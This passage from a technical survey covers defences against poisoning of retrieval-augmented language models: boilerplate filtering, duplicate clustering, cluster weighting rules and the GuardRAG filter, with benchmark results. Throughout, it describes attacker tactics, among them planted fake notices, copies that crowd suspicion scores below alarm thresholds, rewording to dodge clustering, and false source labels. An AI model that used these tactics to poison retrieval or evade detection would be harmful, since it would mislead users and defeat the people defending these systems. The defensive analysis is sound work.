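Another approach is to count how many documents contain each line or phrase and ignore the most common ones. It doesn't depend on HTML, so it also works for support tickets and contracts.

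The idea draws heavily on research on web spam. In *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) report finding more than a million German pages, under 116,654 host names, that all came from one IP address. A program had built each page by joining real German sentences at random. No two pages were near-duplicates, but most of their phrases also appeared on other pages.

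To find more pages of this kind, Fetterly and colleagues took up to 84 five-word phrases from each page in two collections, of 151 million and 96 million pages. They first kept only one page from each group of near-duplicates, so that copies of whole pages wouldn't inflate the counts. They called a phrase popular if it appeared in the samples of at least five pages. On most of the German spam pages, 50 to 80 of the sampled phrases were popular. But popular phrases also made up at least half of the sample on 44% of all pages in the first collection and 29% in the second. The sites with the most repeated phrases included a weather service and several business directories, which generate their pages by filling a fixed template from a database. Fetterly and colleagues suggested that a search engine could give less prominence to sites with many repeated phrases, or index only the original parts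 of each page.

Projects that clean training data now use several versions of the second suggestion:

- *LP Data Pipeline* (2024) removes repeated lines within each web domain, which catches menus and advertising that an extractor has missed.
- *MINT-1T* (2024) removes paragraphs that repeat within 2% of a web crawl. If pages fall into that 2% at random, a line on ten pages has only a 1.6% chance of appearing there twice, while a line on 300 pages has a 98% chance. The method therefore removes "Skip to content" and leaves most rarer repetition alone.
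- *Olmo 3* removes a span of text if a repeated sequence of 500 bytes stands at each end and such sequences cover at least 80% of it. A one-sentence disclaimer in the middle of original text stays.

A very strict filter removes too much. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports an experiment that kept only one copy of every repeated line. This removed 77.8% of the text, and models trained on the rest performed worse than models trained on data where only near-duplicate documents within each crawl were removed.

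These projects aim to remove repeated paragraphs, including an attacker's. A duplicate check needs the attacker's paragraph as evidence, so it should group exact copies using the original text before filtering anything.

#### Giving common phrases less weight

The software can also keep common phrases and reduce their weight. Weighted Jaccard similarity adds up weights instead of counting shingles:

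J = Σ min(w_A, w_B) / Σ max(w_A, w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are a shingle's weights in the two documents, with 0 for a shingle that a document doesn't contain. If each of the 80 boilerplate shingles in the earlier example has a weight of 0.1, their total weight is 8. The unrelated pages then have a similarity of 8/48, or 0.17, and the attack pages have a similarity of 23/33, or 0.70. The gap is nearly as wide as after complete removal. A phrase that the filter wrongly treats as boilerplate also still contributes to the similarity.

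*Duplicate News Story Detection Revisited* (Alonso, Fetterly and Manasse, 2013) compared such weights with SpotSigs, a method that tries to build its signatures only from running text. Theobald, Siddharth and Paepcke (*SpotSigs*, 2008) designed it for news pages. SpotSigs finds very common words, such as "the", "a" and "is", and records the next few content words after each. Menus and headlines contain few of these common words, so they should produce few signatures.

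With two content words per signature, the Halden notice produces "refund, Halden" after "a" and "end, March" after "the". Neither signature includes the telephone number, so a genuine notice with a different number would have the same signatures. SpotSigs is better suited to long articles than to short notices.

Alonso and colleagues ran SpotSigs on a broad collection of news-site pages, and it matched many that shared only boilerplate, such as navigation menu text. In the technical-report version of their paper, they add that the original SpotSigs tests had compared only related stories, so few false matches were possible.

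Their own method ignored common seven-word phrases, defined as those found in more than 42 documents (about 1% of phrases). Its best F1 on human-labelled pairs was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the best version of SpotSigs.

### When an attacker's template passes as boilerplate

Counting the documents that contain a phrase isn't enough to separate boilerplate from spam. In Fetterly and colleagues' second collection, a phrase from the standard notice on internet forums ("may not post attachments you") appeared in the samples of 221,541 pages, and a phrase from a spam template for celebrity videos appeared in 220,530. Any cutoff low enough to remove the spam phrase would also remove the forum phrase.

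The attacker can exploit this by adding more copies. The two attack pages in the earlier example share 15 shingles and have a similarity of 0.60 after boilerplate removal. Suppose the filter discards any shingle that appears in more than 42 documents. Once a 43rd such page is added to the index, the filter discards all 15 shared shingles, and the similarity of every pair falls to 0. Reducing the shingles' weight to 0.1 instead of discarding them doesn't help much here, since the similarity is still only 1.5/11.5, or 0.13.

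Fetterly and colleagues grouped exact and near-exact copies before counting, which stops an attacker from inflating the count with plain copies. Templated pages that differ too much to be grouped still add to the count, as the celebrity spam did.

A better remedy is to count distinct trusted sources instead of documents. The filter might discard a phrase only if it appears in documents from at least five organisations the operator has verified. A warranty disclaimer on 300 pages from 40 known retailers would then count as boilerplate, while a fake refund notice on 300 pages from 60 new accounts would not. Fetterly and colleagues didn't test this rule, but their observations support it. Lists of months and copyright notices appeared on many independent sites, whereas the spam phrases were mostly confined to one site or a network of affiliated sites.

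Host names are a poor way to count sources, since the German spammer had 116,654 of them. IP addresses are not much better today, because unrelated sites often share a hosting service and an attacker can rent many addresses.

A company's own menu appears on only one trusted source, so it needs a separate rule. The software can discard lines that appear on most pages of a verified site, but only when processing that site's pages. This rule should apply only to text the site's owner writes, because an attacker could otherwise post the same notice in most threads of a trusted forum and have it discarded as part of the site's design.

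The scanner by Habler and colleagues suppresses boilerplate by lowering the scores of large clusters after they form, so it can't separate unrelated pages that were grouped because they share boilerplate.

### Legitimate repetition

Even a perfect boilerplate filter leaves many legitimate copies. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), in *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, found that 29.2% of 150 million web pages were very similar to other pages. In one test query mentioned by Fröbe and colleagues, 40 of the 47 relevant documents were near-duplicates of a single Wikipedia article. That article would look like a serious attack if judged by cluster size alone.

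The most familiar case is syndicated news, where many sites receive articles from the same agencies, change the headline or captions, and add some local material. Removing the boilerplate leaves the shared main text, so the similarity between the copies goes up. The operator can recognise these clusters only by their publishers or by an agency credit that somebody has checked.

Product pages have the opposite problem, because little text remains after the boilerplate is removed. In Foley's collection, the main text had a median length of 2,095 characters for product pages and 9,669 for articles. Two models of the same heater may differ only in wattage and price.

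Statutes and contract clauses have to be repeated word for word, since a paraphrase could change their legal meaning. Dozens of law firms may quote the same section, and an amended version may differ from the old one by a single word. The operator can mark official texts as known sources and leave exact quotations of them out of the duplicate count, but should still count copies with a changed word or number.

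Companies also keep successive versions of manuals and policies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that 24% of passages were exact duplicates in a collection of 1,526 passages built to resemble a company's versioned documents and standard answers. The collection was artificial, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the index records which documents are versions of each other, the defence can count them as one document.

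#### Repeated facts within one document

Long documents also repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this on questions from two benchmarks, MMLongBench-Doc and MMDocRAG, which mark where in a document the answer is. They looked for other places that stated the same fact about the same thing with the same value. In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the questions had at least one such place. In MMDocRAG, 28% had an unmarked passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself.

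A language model made these annotations, and two people independently checked 60 questions. They found some repetitions it had missed, and the corrected estimates are 30–33% and 34–36%. The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 15 questions per benchmark that the model had marked as free of copies.

The rate of repetition depends heavily on the type of document. Facts were repeated for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports (54%), where the same figure often appears in several statements and a summary, but for only 4% of questions about tutorial slides. All these rates are shares of questions, so they don't measure how many passages in an index are copies. In about half of the MMLongBench-Doc cases, the repetition was between text and an image, such as a sentence that restates a chart. Comparing text passages wouldn't link the two.

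Several passages from one annual report may still support the same answer, which is another reason to count the documents in a cluster rather than the passages. This repetition also limits the damage when a defence removes an honest passage by mistake. Yuan and colleagues took 32 questions about repeated facts, all of which GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly. The model still answered 94% correctly when they hid the marked location of the fact, and 53% when they hid every known location.

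## Adjusting scores by cluster size

Once copies are clustered, a defence needs a rule for how cluster size changes a score. The scanner by Habler and colleagues has a deduplication detector that does this, described in one short paragraph. The detector groups passages by text hash if the index stores hashes, and finds near-duplicates with a nearest-neighbour search and a distance threshold. It then applies "boilerplate suppression", downweighting large clusters because they often consist of templated content. Documents in a cluster "receive adjusted scores based on cluster size".

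### What the specification leaves out

Habler and colleagues give no formula for the adjustment and no value for the distance threshold. The word "downweight" suggests that scores fall as clusters grow, but they don't say how fast or whether small clusters are treated differently from large ones.

The deduplication detector's effect on the final result is also unclear. The scanner's combined suspicion score is a weighted sum of its detectors' scores, with default weights of 1.0 for the hub-rate z-score, 0.5 for hubs within one topic, 0.5 for hubs that cross between text and images, 0.3 for spread across topics and 0.2 for stability under small changes to the query. No weight is listed for deduplication, so the detector may add nothing by default, or it may change the other scores in a separate step.

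No experiment in the paper tests this detector alone. One experiment compares the hub-rate detector with and without the topic-spread detector, and another tests the stability detector. Nothing in the description of the main benchmarks suggests that planted hubs were copies of one another. The scan of a million web passages used all the detectors, but the paper reports only combined scores for it.

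Cisco's announcement of the tool, *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* by Chang, Habler and Narajala, lists four detectors but omits this one. The paper also lists four, but it includes deduplication and treats topic and modality awareness separately.

The detector has the practical advantage of working with keyword search as well as with embeddings, whereas the topic-spread and stability detectors need embedded queries. The scanner is open source, so an operator can read the code to see what the adjustment does, and should then test it by planting some copies.

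### Cluster size and suspicion

If the adjustment lowers suspicion scores for large clusters, it can hide an attack.

Habler and colleagues recommend investigating any document with a combined score above 10. Suppose a hub scores 15, about as high as the planted hubs in their tests, and the defence divides each score by √n, where n is the number of documents in the cluster. With three copies in the cluster, each score drops to 8.7, below the threshold. Without the adjustment, all three would be flagged, and the attacker would need far more copies to hide by crowding.

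Raising suspicion scores with cluster size can flag honest articles that are widely copied. On the million web passages, 99% of scores were at or below 2.3. If the defence multiplies scores by √n, where n is the cluster size, an honest article that scores 2.3 reaches 10.3 in a cluster of twenty copies. News agencies produce clusters of that size every day. An attacker could also add copies of an honest article to get it flagged.

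| Documents in cluster | Planted hub, score divided by √n | Honest article, score multiplied by √n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 10.3 |

An operator can limit repeated alarms by raising one per cluster instead of lowering the scores of large clusters. Most large clusters in an ordinary index are legitimate, and a reviewer doesn't want a separate alarm for every copy of a disclaimer, but lowering the scores could make a cluster look safer than it is.

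#### Scoring the cluster as one unit

A better approach is to treat the cluster as if it were a single document and calculate its hub rate directly. The pooled hub rate of a cluster is

(test queries with at least one member in the top-k) / (all test queries)

The hundred copies in the earlier example share ten places per query, so each has a hub rate of only 3%. But at least one of them appears for 30% of the queries, so their pooled hub rate is 30%. This is the same as the rate for the original document alone, so adding copies no longer lowers the score.

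The software can't work out a cluster's hub rate from the hub rates of its documents. Adding them gives 300%, because the sum counts a query once for every copy it returns. Instead, the software has to take the result lists, replace each document's name with the name of its cluster, and count each cluster once per query. With 10,000 queries and 20 results each, there are only 200,000 entries to process. If the software weights appearances by position and closeness, as the scanner does, it should use the largest weight in each cluster for each query, not the sum.

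Pooling still works reasonably well when clustering is incomplete. The next table assumes the defence splits the hundred copies into equal groups and the ten copies returned for each query are chosen at random.

| Copies in each group | Number of groups | Pooled hub rate of each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 30% |
| 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 5 | 20 | 12% |
| 2 | 50 | 6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Even groups of five have a hub rate well above the normal range of 2–5%. A defence that finds only pairs gains little.

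Reviewing clusters instead of documents also keeps copies from using up the alert budget. The scanner labels the top 1% of documents as high risk, which is 50 documents in an index of 5,000. A hundred equally suspicious copies could fill all 50 places and push a second, unrelated hub off the list, but they take only one place when grouped as a cluster.

#### Large honest clusters

Pooling can make legitimate templated pages look like a hub. Suppose a retailer has 200 product pages built from one template, and each appears for a different 0.1% of the test queries. If the defence groups them into one cluster, the cluster's pooled hub rate is 20%, even though no single page appears often.

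The average number of places a cluster holds when it appears in a query's results helps to distinguish the hundred copies from the product pages. It equals the sum of the members' hub rates divided by the pooled rate, which is 300/30 = 10 for the copies and 20/20 = 1 for the product pages. An attacker can avoid a high number by writing ten templated notices and aiming each at different queries, as the kettle and heater notices do. The operator then has to check who submitted the pages or scan one topic at a time.

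An attacker might also try to make a legitimate page look malicious by publishing variants of it that reach many other queries. The variants raise the cluster's pooled hub rate but not the legitimate page's own rate. The defence should therefore keep both rates and use the pooled one to decide which clusters to inspect, not to mark every member as malicious. Jiao and colleagues also score whole clusters, but they apply a different formula to the results of a single query.

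### Cluster size and ranking weight

Lowering the ranking weight of copies, unlike lowering their suspicion score, does limit an attack. The question is by how much. A simple family of rules gives each document in a cluster of n a weight of n^(−p), where p is a number the designer chooses. The total weight of the cluster is then

n × n^(−p) = n^(1−p)

| p | Weight of each of 16 copies | Total for 2 copies | Total for 16 copies | Total for 100 copies |
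|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1.4 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/256 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/100 |

If p is below 1, an attacker still gains from every extra copy because it increases the total. At p = 0.5, an attacker who wants the influence of ten documents needs a hundred, which is a minor obstacle when a small language model can write them.

If p is above 1, every extra copy reduces the cluster's total weight. This penalises copied fakes more heavily, but it also lets an attacker push an honest page down the rankings by copying it. At p = 2, fifteen copies of Halden's genuine refund notice cut its total weight from 1 to 1/16. The fraudster then posts a single fake notice in different words, which keeps its full weight of 1.

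At p = 1 the total is always 1, so nobody can raise or lower a text's influence by copying it. No other value of p has this property, and p = 1 is the right default for a cluster of true copies.

The adjustment depends on finding the copies. If the defence misses 8% of them, as in the news simulation by Metales and colleagues, and counts each missed copy as a separate document, a hundred copies have a total weight of about 9, nearly as much as they would have at p = 0.5 with perfect detection.

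#### Why the rule fails in a ranked list

The calculation above assumes that weights add up, as in a vote. A top-k list works differently, because each document has to beat a cutoff by itself. Suppose Halden's genuine notice has a similarity of 0.80 to a customer's question and the cutoff is 0.68. Any factor below 0.85 then removes the notice from the results. If the fraudster adds a single copy, n is 2 and the notice's score falls to 0.57 at p = 0.5 and 0.40 at p = 1. In both cases, the notice and the copy drop out. An attacker can therefore remove a page from a ranked list by adding one copy, even at p = 1.

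For a ranked list, the equivalent of p = 1 is to give each cluster one place and leave its score unchanged. The fraudster's seven copies then take one place instead of seven, which frees six for other passages. If someone copies the genuine notice, the notice keeps its score of 0.80 and its place, provided the software shows the genuine version.

The choice of score for the cluster is less obvious. If the cluster uses its highest member score, an attacker can still gain by rewording the copies, since each version is another chance of a close match. Using the score of one fixed representative removes this advantage, but a cluster of templated pages may then be represented by the heater page when a customer asks about kettles. For templated pages, the highest score is probably the better choice despite the risk.

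Neither method stops fake documents from outweighing genuine ones within a cluster. If fifteen fake notices join one genuine notice and the software divides the cluster's weight equally among them, 15/16 of that weight supports the wrong telephone number, even though the cluster as a whole has no more influence than before. This is another reason to separate members that disagree on such details.

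#### When the documents are only partly copies

Counting a cluster as one document discards evidence if its members are partly independent. Two newspapers may use the same agency text, for instance, but one of them may also have phoned the company to check it. Both the formula for correlated reports, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and a compromise of p = 0.5 give some credit for agreement, but the formula is safer because it limits what an attacker can gain. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, it never counts a cluster as more than two documents, whereas setting p = 0.5 counts a cluster of 1,600 as 40.

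The designer still has to choose ρ. A value close to 1 is prudent for documents from unknown accounts, because an attacker will try to make copies look less correlated than they are.

If members of a cluster disagree, how the software picks the cluster's single vote also matters. Shao and colleagues calculated the error of two such rules in their puzzles, without using a language model. One rule keeps only the earliest report from each source, and the other counts the majority of the source's three reports as one vote. When the reports were fully independent, the typical error was 21 percentage points for the earliest report and 14 for the majority. At a dependence of 0.6, the typical error was 11 points for the earliest report and 3.5 for the majority.

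In those puzzles, the majority is more accurate because it uses all three reports, but nobody is trying to deceive. An attacker who can join a cluster can also supply its majority, so keeping a trusted or early version is safer, even though it is less accurate on average.

### A vote between planted and honest reports

Suppose a system retrieves ten documents about a claim and judges it by a weighted vote. Six are planted copies that support the claim, and four are genuine reports that contradict it. If the four reports are independent, each is a cluster of one and has a weight of 1. If they are reprints of one syndicated story, they form a cluster of four. The table shows the planted copies' share of the vote.

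| Weight per document | Four independent reports | Four copies of one story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 60% | 60% |
| n^(−0.5) | 38% | 55% |
| n^(−1) | 20% | 50% |
| n^(−2) | 4% | 40% |

Without an adjustment, the attacker wins by six votes to four. With p = 1, the six copies count as one and lose to four independent reports. They tie with the syndicated story, because its copies also count as one.

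At p = 2 the planted side does worse in both columns, but only because the attacker made more copies than the news agency did. An attacker who knows the rule would plant one document instead of six. That document would have a weight of 1, compared with a total of 1/4 for the syndicated story, and would get 80% of the vote.

The result is much worse if the defence finds only verbatim copies. The attacker rewords all six documents, so each keeps a weight of 1. The honest newspapers have printed the agency's text word for word, so the defence reduces them to one vote. The planted side now has six votes out of seven, or 86%, compared with 60% without the defence. Before using cluster size in a vote, an operator therefore needs to know that the clustering catches reworded copies about as well as reprints.

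#### What counts as one source

The tie with the syndicated story is correct, because four reprints of one story come from a single act of reporting and their number is little evidence of whether the story is true. The operator has to break the tie another way, such as by comparing the news agency's record with that of an unknown account.

Similar wording is only a rough sign that documents share a source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a language-model prompt for grouping sources by "evidence root", the original source of their support for a claim. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release share a root, while separate interviews, experiments or measurements have different ones. An answer passes if its sources have at least two roots. Four newspapers that each rewrite one press release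 therefore count once, although they might count as four in a text comparison.

Earlier research on combining databases dealt with the same problem. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) describes how copying between sources inflates the vote for whatever value they share. In its example, two of five sources copy from another, one exactly and one with a change. An error in the copied source can then get up to three of the five votes.

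*Data Fusion* (2015) explains how to detect such copying from the values themselves. Agreement on false values is much stronger evidence of copying than agreement on true ones, because accurate sources will agree on many facts independently. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If one copies the other, the figures are 80% and 20%. A shared correct answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25, while a shared error multiplies them by 50.

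This could help with reworded documents, which may share few words but repeat the same invented model number or wrong date. An attacker who gives every copy the same false telephone number can't vary the number without weakening the attack. However, the operator needs some trusted information to know which details are wrong.

#### Votes and language models

A program can apply fractional weights when it counts votes, but a language model only reads the passages. Telling the model to give a passage one-sixth of the usual weight may have little effect or an unexpected one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the claimed origin of a message changes its influence even when nothing in the text confirms it. An attacker may therefore gain from labeling passages with false origins.

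Metales and colleagues tested a false label, a note describing three identical copies as independent reports. The label didn't significantly raise acceptance for any of their four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 69% of the claims with the note and 100% when three reports were worded differently. It seems to respond more to the wording than to the label. Giving the model one passage per cluster is more dependable than giving it all the copies with weights.

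### When similarity is a matter of degree

The rules so far treat two documents as either copies or not. Similarity varies continuously, so a hard threshold makes the weights jump. Suppose the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.90, and the results contain one planted document and two honest reports. If the honest reports have a similarity of 0.899, all three documents count separately and the planted one gets a third of the weight. If a small edit raises the similarity to 0.901, the honest reports form a cluster and the planted document gets half the weight.

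Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, look for rules that avoid such jumps. Their main application is combining tests of AI models into one benchmark score, where several similar tests could otherwise count too much. The mathematics applies to any collection of items with a distance between them. A weighting function takes a finite set of items and gives each a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They require five properties:

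- **Positivity:** every item has a weight above zero.
- **Symmetry:** items in equivalent positions have equal weights. If all distances are equal, so are all weights.
- **Clone fairness:** two items that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
- **Continuity:** moving every item slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- **Locality:** adding a near-copy of an item has almost no effect on the weights of items at least a distance α away from that item.

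Under positivity, an attacker can't reduce a page's weight to zero by copying it, but can still make the weight too small to be useful. For example, a page with 599 exact copies gets 1/600 of the cluster's weight. The framework treats copies equally and leaves the choice of the best version to a separate ranking step.

#### Why the total cannot stay exactly fixed

The list does not require the total weight of a group of near-copies to approach the weight of a single item as the group shrinks to a point. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this requirement, combined with symmetry, makes clone fairness impossible. The requirement may seem natural because, at p = 1, a cluster's total weight stays the same however many copies it contains.

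The example has one item far from three others that are close together. If the items were documents, the distant one might be a repair guide, and the other three might be a genuine refund notice, a near-identical copy of it, and a fake notice that differs slightly more.

1. Seen from far enough away, the three notices are one item. The guide gets 1/2 of the weight and the notices share the other 1/2.
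2. Seen more closely, the genuine notice and its copy are still one item, and the fake is another. Each gets 1/4.
3. The genuine notice and its copy share their 1/4, so each gets 1/8, while the fake keeps 1/4.

The fake notice has twice the weight of the genuine one, even though all three notices may be almost identical. If the three were equally far apart, each would have a weight of 1/6 by symmetry. The weights in the two arrangements remain different no matter how close the arrangements are to each other.

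An attacker could exploit this by copying the genuine notice, which would cut its weight from 1/4 to 1/8 and leave the fake notice at 1/4. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore keep clone fairness and accept that a group's total may change slightly when someone adds a near-copy, as long as distant items are hardly affected.

#### Voting by neighbourhood

One way to weight items is to imagine a voter at every point in space. Each voter divides one vote equally among the items within a radius r. An item's weight is its share of all the votes. Copies split the votes of mostly the same voters, so adding another copy brings in few new votes.

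For example, suppose the documents lie on a line, r is 1, and an honest document is far from everything else. The honest document and a planted document elsewhere on the line each get the votes from a stretch of length 2, so each has half the weight. If the attacker adds a copy at a distance d of at most 2 from the planted document, the two planted documents together cover a stretch of length 2 + d, and their combined share of the weight is (2 + d)/(4 + d).

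| Distance between the two planted documents | Combined share, neighbourhood voting | Combined share, clusters with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |

The copies' combined share rises gradually instead of jumping at the threshold. Twenty copies that all lie within the stretch of 0.2 still have a 52% share, compared with 95% if all documents had equal weight.

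Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the method has all five properties for straight-line distance in any number of dimensions. The proof doesn't apply to some other distances, and they give an example where symmetry fails. The proof covers embeddings of length 1 if the software uses the straight-line distance between them.

The exact weights are difficult to calculate because ten documents can divide the space into as many as 1,023 regions, and the number roughly doubles with each further document. Sampling random voters avoids this calculation. For 95% confidence that all ten weights are within one percentage point of their true values, the formula gives a sample size of about 2.9 million voters per document. This is a safe upper limit and fewer may be enough, but it is a lot of computation for one query.

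High-dimensional embeddings add another difficulty. In 1,024 dimensions, two neighbourhoods whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share only about 11% of their volume, so the method would treat the two documents as nearly independent. For the neighbourhoods of two copies 0.20 apart (a cosine similarity of 0.98) to share half their volume, the radius has to be about 4.8. The locality guarantee then covers only documents more than 9.5 apart, but embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so it applies to none of them. The weights may still behave well in practice.

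#### Averaging over thresholds

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, present a simpler method that works with any distance. They apply it to news feeds, where the weights are the probabilities of showing each post. Instead of choosing one threshold, the software uses every threshold from 0 to α and averages the results:

1. At each threshold, it links all documents that are no further apart than the threshold.
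2. It groups documents that have exactly the same links, counting each document as linked to itself.
3. It gives every group the same total weight and divides this equally within the group.
4. It averages each document's weight over all the thresholds.

Ten documents have at most 45 different distances between them, so the links change at most 45 times and the software can calculate the average exactly. This is practical for a list of search results.

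In the vote between six planted copies and four independent reports, let α be 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875. Suppose every pair of copies is 0.10 apart, and the independent reports are more than 0.5 from one another and from the copies. Thresholds below 0.10 treat all ten documents as separate, so the copies have 60% of the weight. The remaining thresholds put the copies in one group out of five, so they have 20%. Thresholds below 0.10 make up a fifth of the range, so the copies' average weight is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

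| Planted copies | Equal weights | Copies 0.10 apart (cosine 0.995) | Copies 0.30 apart (cosine 0.955) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 28% | 44% |
| 60 | 94% | 35% | 64% |
| 600 | 99% | 36% | 68% |

The attacker's share soon stops growing as copies are added, but the level it reaches depends on how different the copies are. With copies 0.30 apart, the attacker still gets a majority. A single threshold of 0.5 would limit the attacker to 20% in every row. The smoother method is therefore weaker when the operator has chosen a good threshold, but it fails gradually when the operator has chosen a poor one.

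Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's total weight that doesn't depend on the number of copies. If the thresholds count equally and all copies lie within a distance ρ of a target document, the limit is

(original weight of all documents near the target) + 2 × |S|² × ρ/α

Here |S| is the number of documents before the attacker adds the copies, and under the grouping rule above, "near" means closer than α. This limit is very loose. With one planted document, four honest reports, ρ = 0.10 and α = 0.5, it comes to 0.2 + 10, or 1,020%. It would be useful only if the copies were within about 0.008 of the target. The table is a better guide than the theorem to what happens in this example.

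The experiments also used synthetic data. In one, an attacker added 20 variants of a post to a feed of 26 posts. With equal weights, the campaign had nearly half of the total weight. The new method reduced this to about the weight of a few independent posts, but it also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users. In random feeds of 30 posts, the campaign's share levelled off as the campaign grew, at a value roughly proportional to ρ/α.

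#### Explaining a lower weight

A publisher can't always find out which documents lowered a page's weight by deleting each one and seeing how much the page gains. Berriaud and colleagues prove that, for every rule that assigns weights from the links alone and satisfies symmetry and locality, there is some set of documents where deleting one lowers another's weight. They also consider deleting a link between two documents. No rule with the strictest form of locality always has the expected effect, which is that both documents gain weight in the same proportion and those around them lose weight.

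One suggested test has the software add an imaginary copy of document A and measure how much weight document B loses. At a similarity threshold where the six planted copies form one of five equally weighted groups, each copy has 3.33% of the total weight. A seventh copy would reduce this to 2.86% and leave the weights of the honest reports unchanged. The operator can then tell a publisher which documents its page shares weight with.

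### The choice of distance

Both papers take the distance as given, but most of the difficulty is in choosing it. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. One minus the cosine similarity, a common choice in search software, doesn't satisfy it. For three embeddings at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°, each 30° step has a distance of 0.13, but the direct distance from the first to the last is 0.50. The straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1 satisfies the inequality.

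The distance also has to reflect what makes documents count as copies. Berriaud and colleagues warn that ordinary text similarity may miss documents reworded by a language model. They suggest building on existing measures for finding coordinated accounts, such as shared links, reused images and similar timing. An operator who records each document's submitting account and arrival time could use some of these measures.

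The operator must also choose α, and an attacker who knows it can place copies just beyond that distance. Berriaud and colleagues suggest setting α by how far a text can move before it stops supporting the same claim. With real encoders, honest documents may lie within the same range. Lee and Kim found that 12.1% of honest same-topic pairs had an E5 cosine similarity of at least 0.90, which is a distance of 0.45. An α of 0.5 would therefore take some weight from at least that share of honest pairs, though pairs near the limit would lose less than close copies. No formula can prevent this if texts by independent authors who agree are as close together as one author's copies.

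## Removing suspicious clusters at query time

A defence can remove a suspicious cluster before the language model reads it, instead of lowering the cluster's weight. Several defences do this using only the passages retrieved for one query. When a query retrieves ten passages, comparing them is quick because they form only 45 pairs, and the software only has to check clusters that could affect the answer. However, it can find at most ten copies of a notice, even if the index contains a hundred.

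GuardRAG, the defence by Jiao and colleagues, removes the most suspicious tight cluster. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) and *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also look for passages that are unusually close together. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and keeps the largest set of passages that agree.

### How GuardRAG works

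GuardRAG processes each query in six steps:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five.
2. It treats two passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 as duplicates and keeps only the higher-ranked one.
3. It measures the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. The middle of that gap becomes the clustering threshold.
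4. It groups the passages by average linkage, using that threshold.
5. It gives each cluster of three or more passages a suspicion score.
6. It removes the cluster with the highest score and passes the rest to the language model. If no cluster has three members, everything stays.

In one published example, the question is what a football historians' federation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The correct answer is the world's best goalkeeper, but five planted passages give it as the world's best defender. The sorted nearest-neighbour distances are 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.61, 0.61, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.95. The largest gap is between 0.36 and 0.61, so the threshold is 0.49. The five planted passages form a cluster and the other five stay separate. After GuardRAG removes the cluster, the model answers correctly.

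Setting the threshold separately for each query works better than a fixed threshold. On the MS MARCO questions, a fixed threshold of 0.6 removed 83% of the planted passages and 24% of the legitimate ones, while the gap rule removed 95% of the planted ones and 10% of the legitimate ones. However, every list of distances has a largest gap, even when there is no attack. GuardRAG therefore doesn't cluster if the threshold is above 0.70, which is 80% of the average distance between legitimate results in a sample of 300 queries.

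The suspicion score of a cluster with n passages is

r × log(n + 1) × 1/(σ + ε)

r is the cosine similarity between the query and the cluster's mean embedding, and σ is the average distance of the cluster's passages from that mean. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Size has a modest effect on this score. When a cluster grows from three passages to six, the size factor rises from log 4 = 1.39 to log 7 = 1.95, an increase of 40%. A cluster of three gets the same increase in score if its passages move 29% closer to their mean. Growth also tends to raise σ slightly, which offsets part of the gain. If all the passages are equally far apart, the same growth raises the score by only about 26%. GuardRAG never removes a cluster of fewer than three passages, so size matters most at that minimum.

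### Results against planted passages

Jiao and colleagues tested the defence on 100 questions from each of three question sets. They compared it with ReliabilityRAG, RobustRAG and InstructRAG. RobustRAG gets an answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. InstructRAG has the model explain which passages are useful before it answers. The table shows attack success rates on HotpotQA for the version of Zou and colleagues' attack that needs no access to the retriever. Every defence received the same ten candidate passages.

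| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| InstructRAG | 27% | 87% | 44% | 80% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

The attack that optimises each passage against the retriever was harder to stop. With five planted passages, it succeeded on about 6% of the HotpotQA and Natural Questions targets and 16% of the MS MARCO targets, averaged over six models, including GPT-5. On MS MARCO, all the planted passages fell into one cluster for only 82% of the queries.

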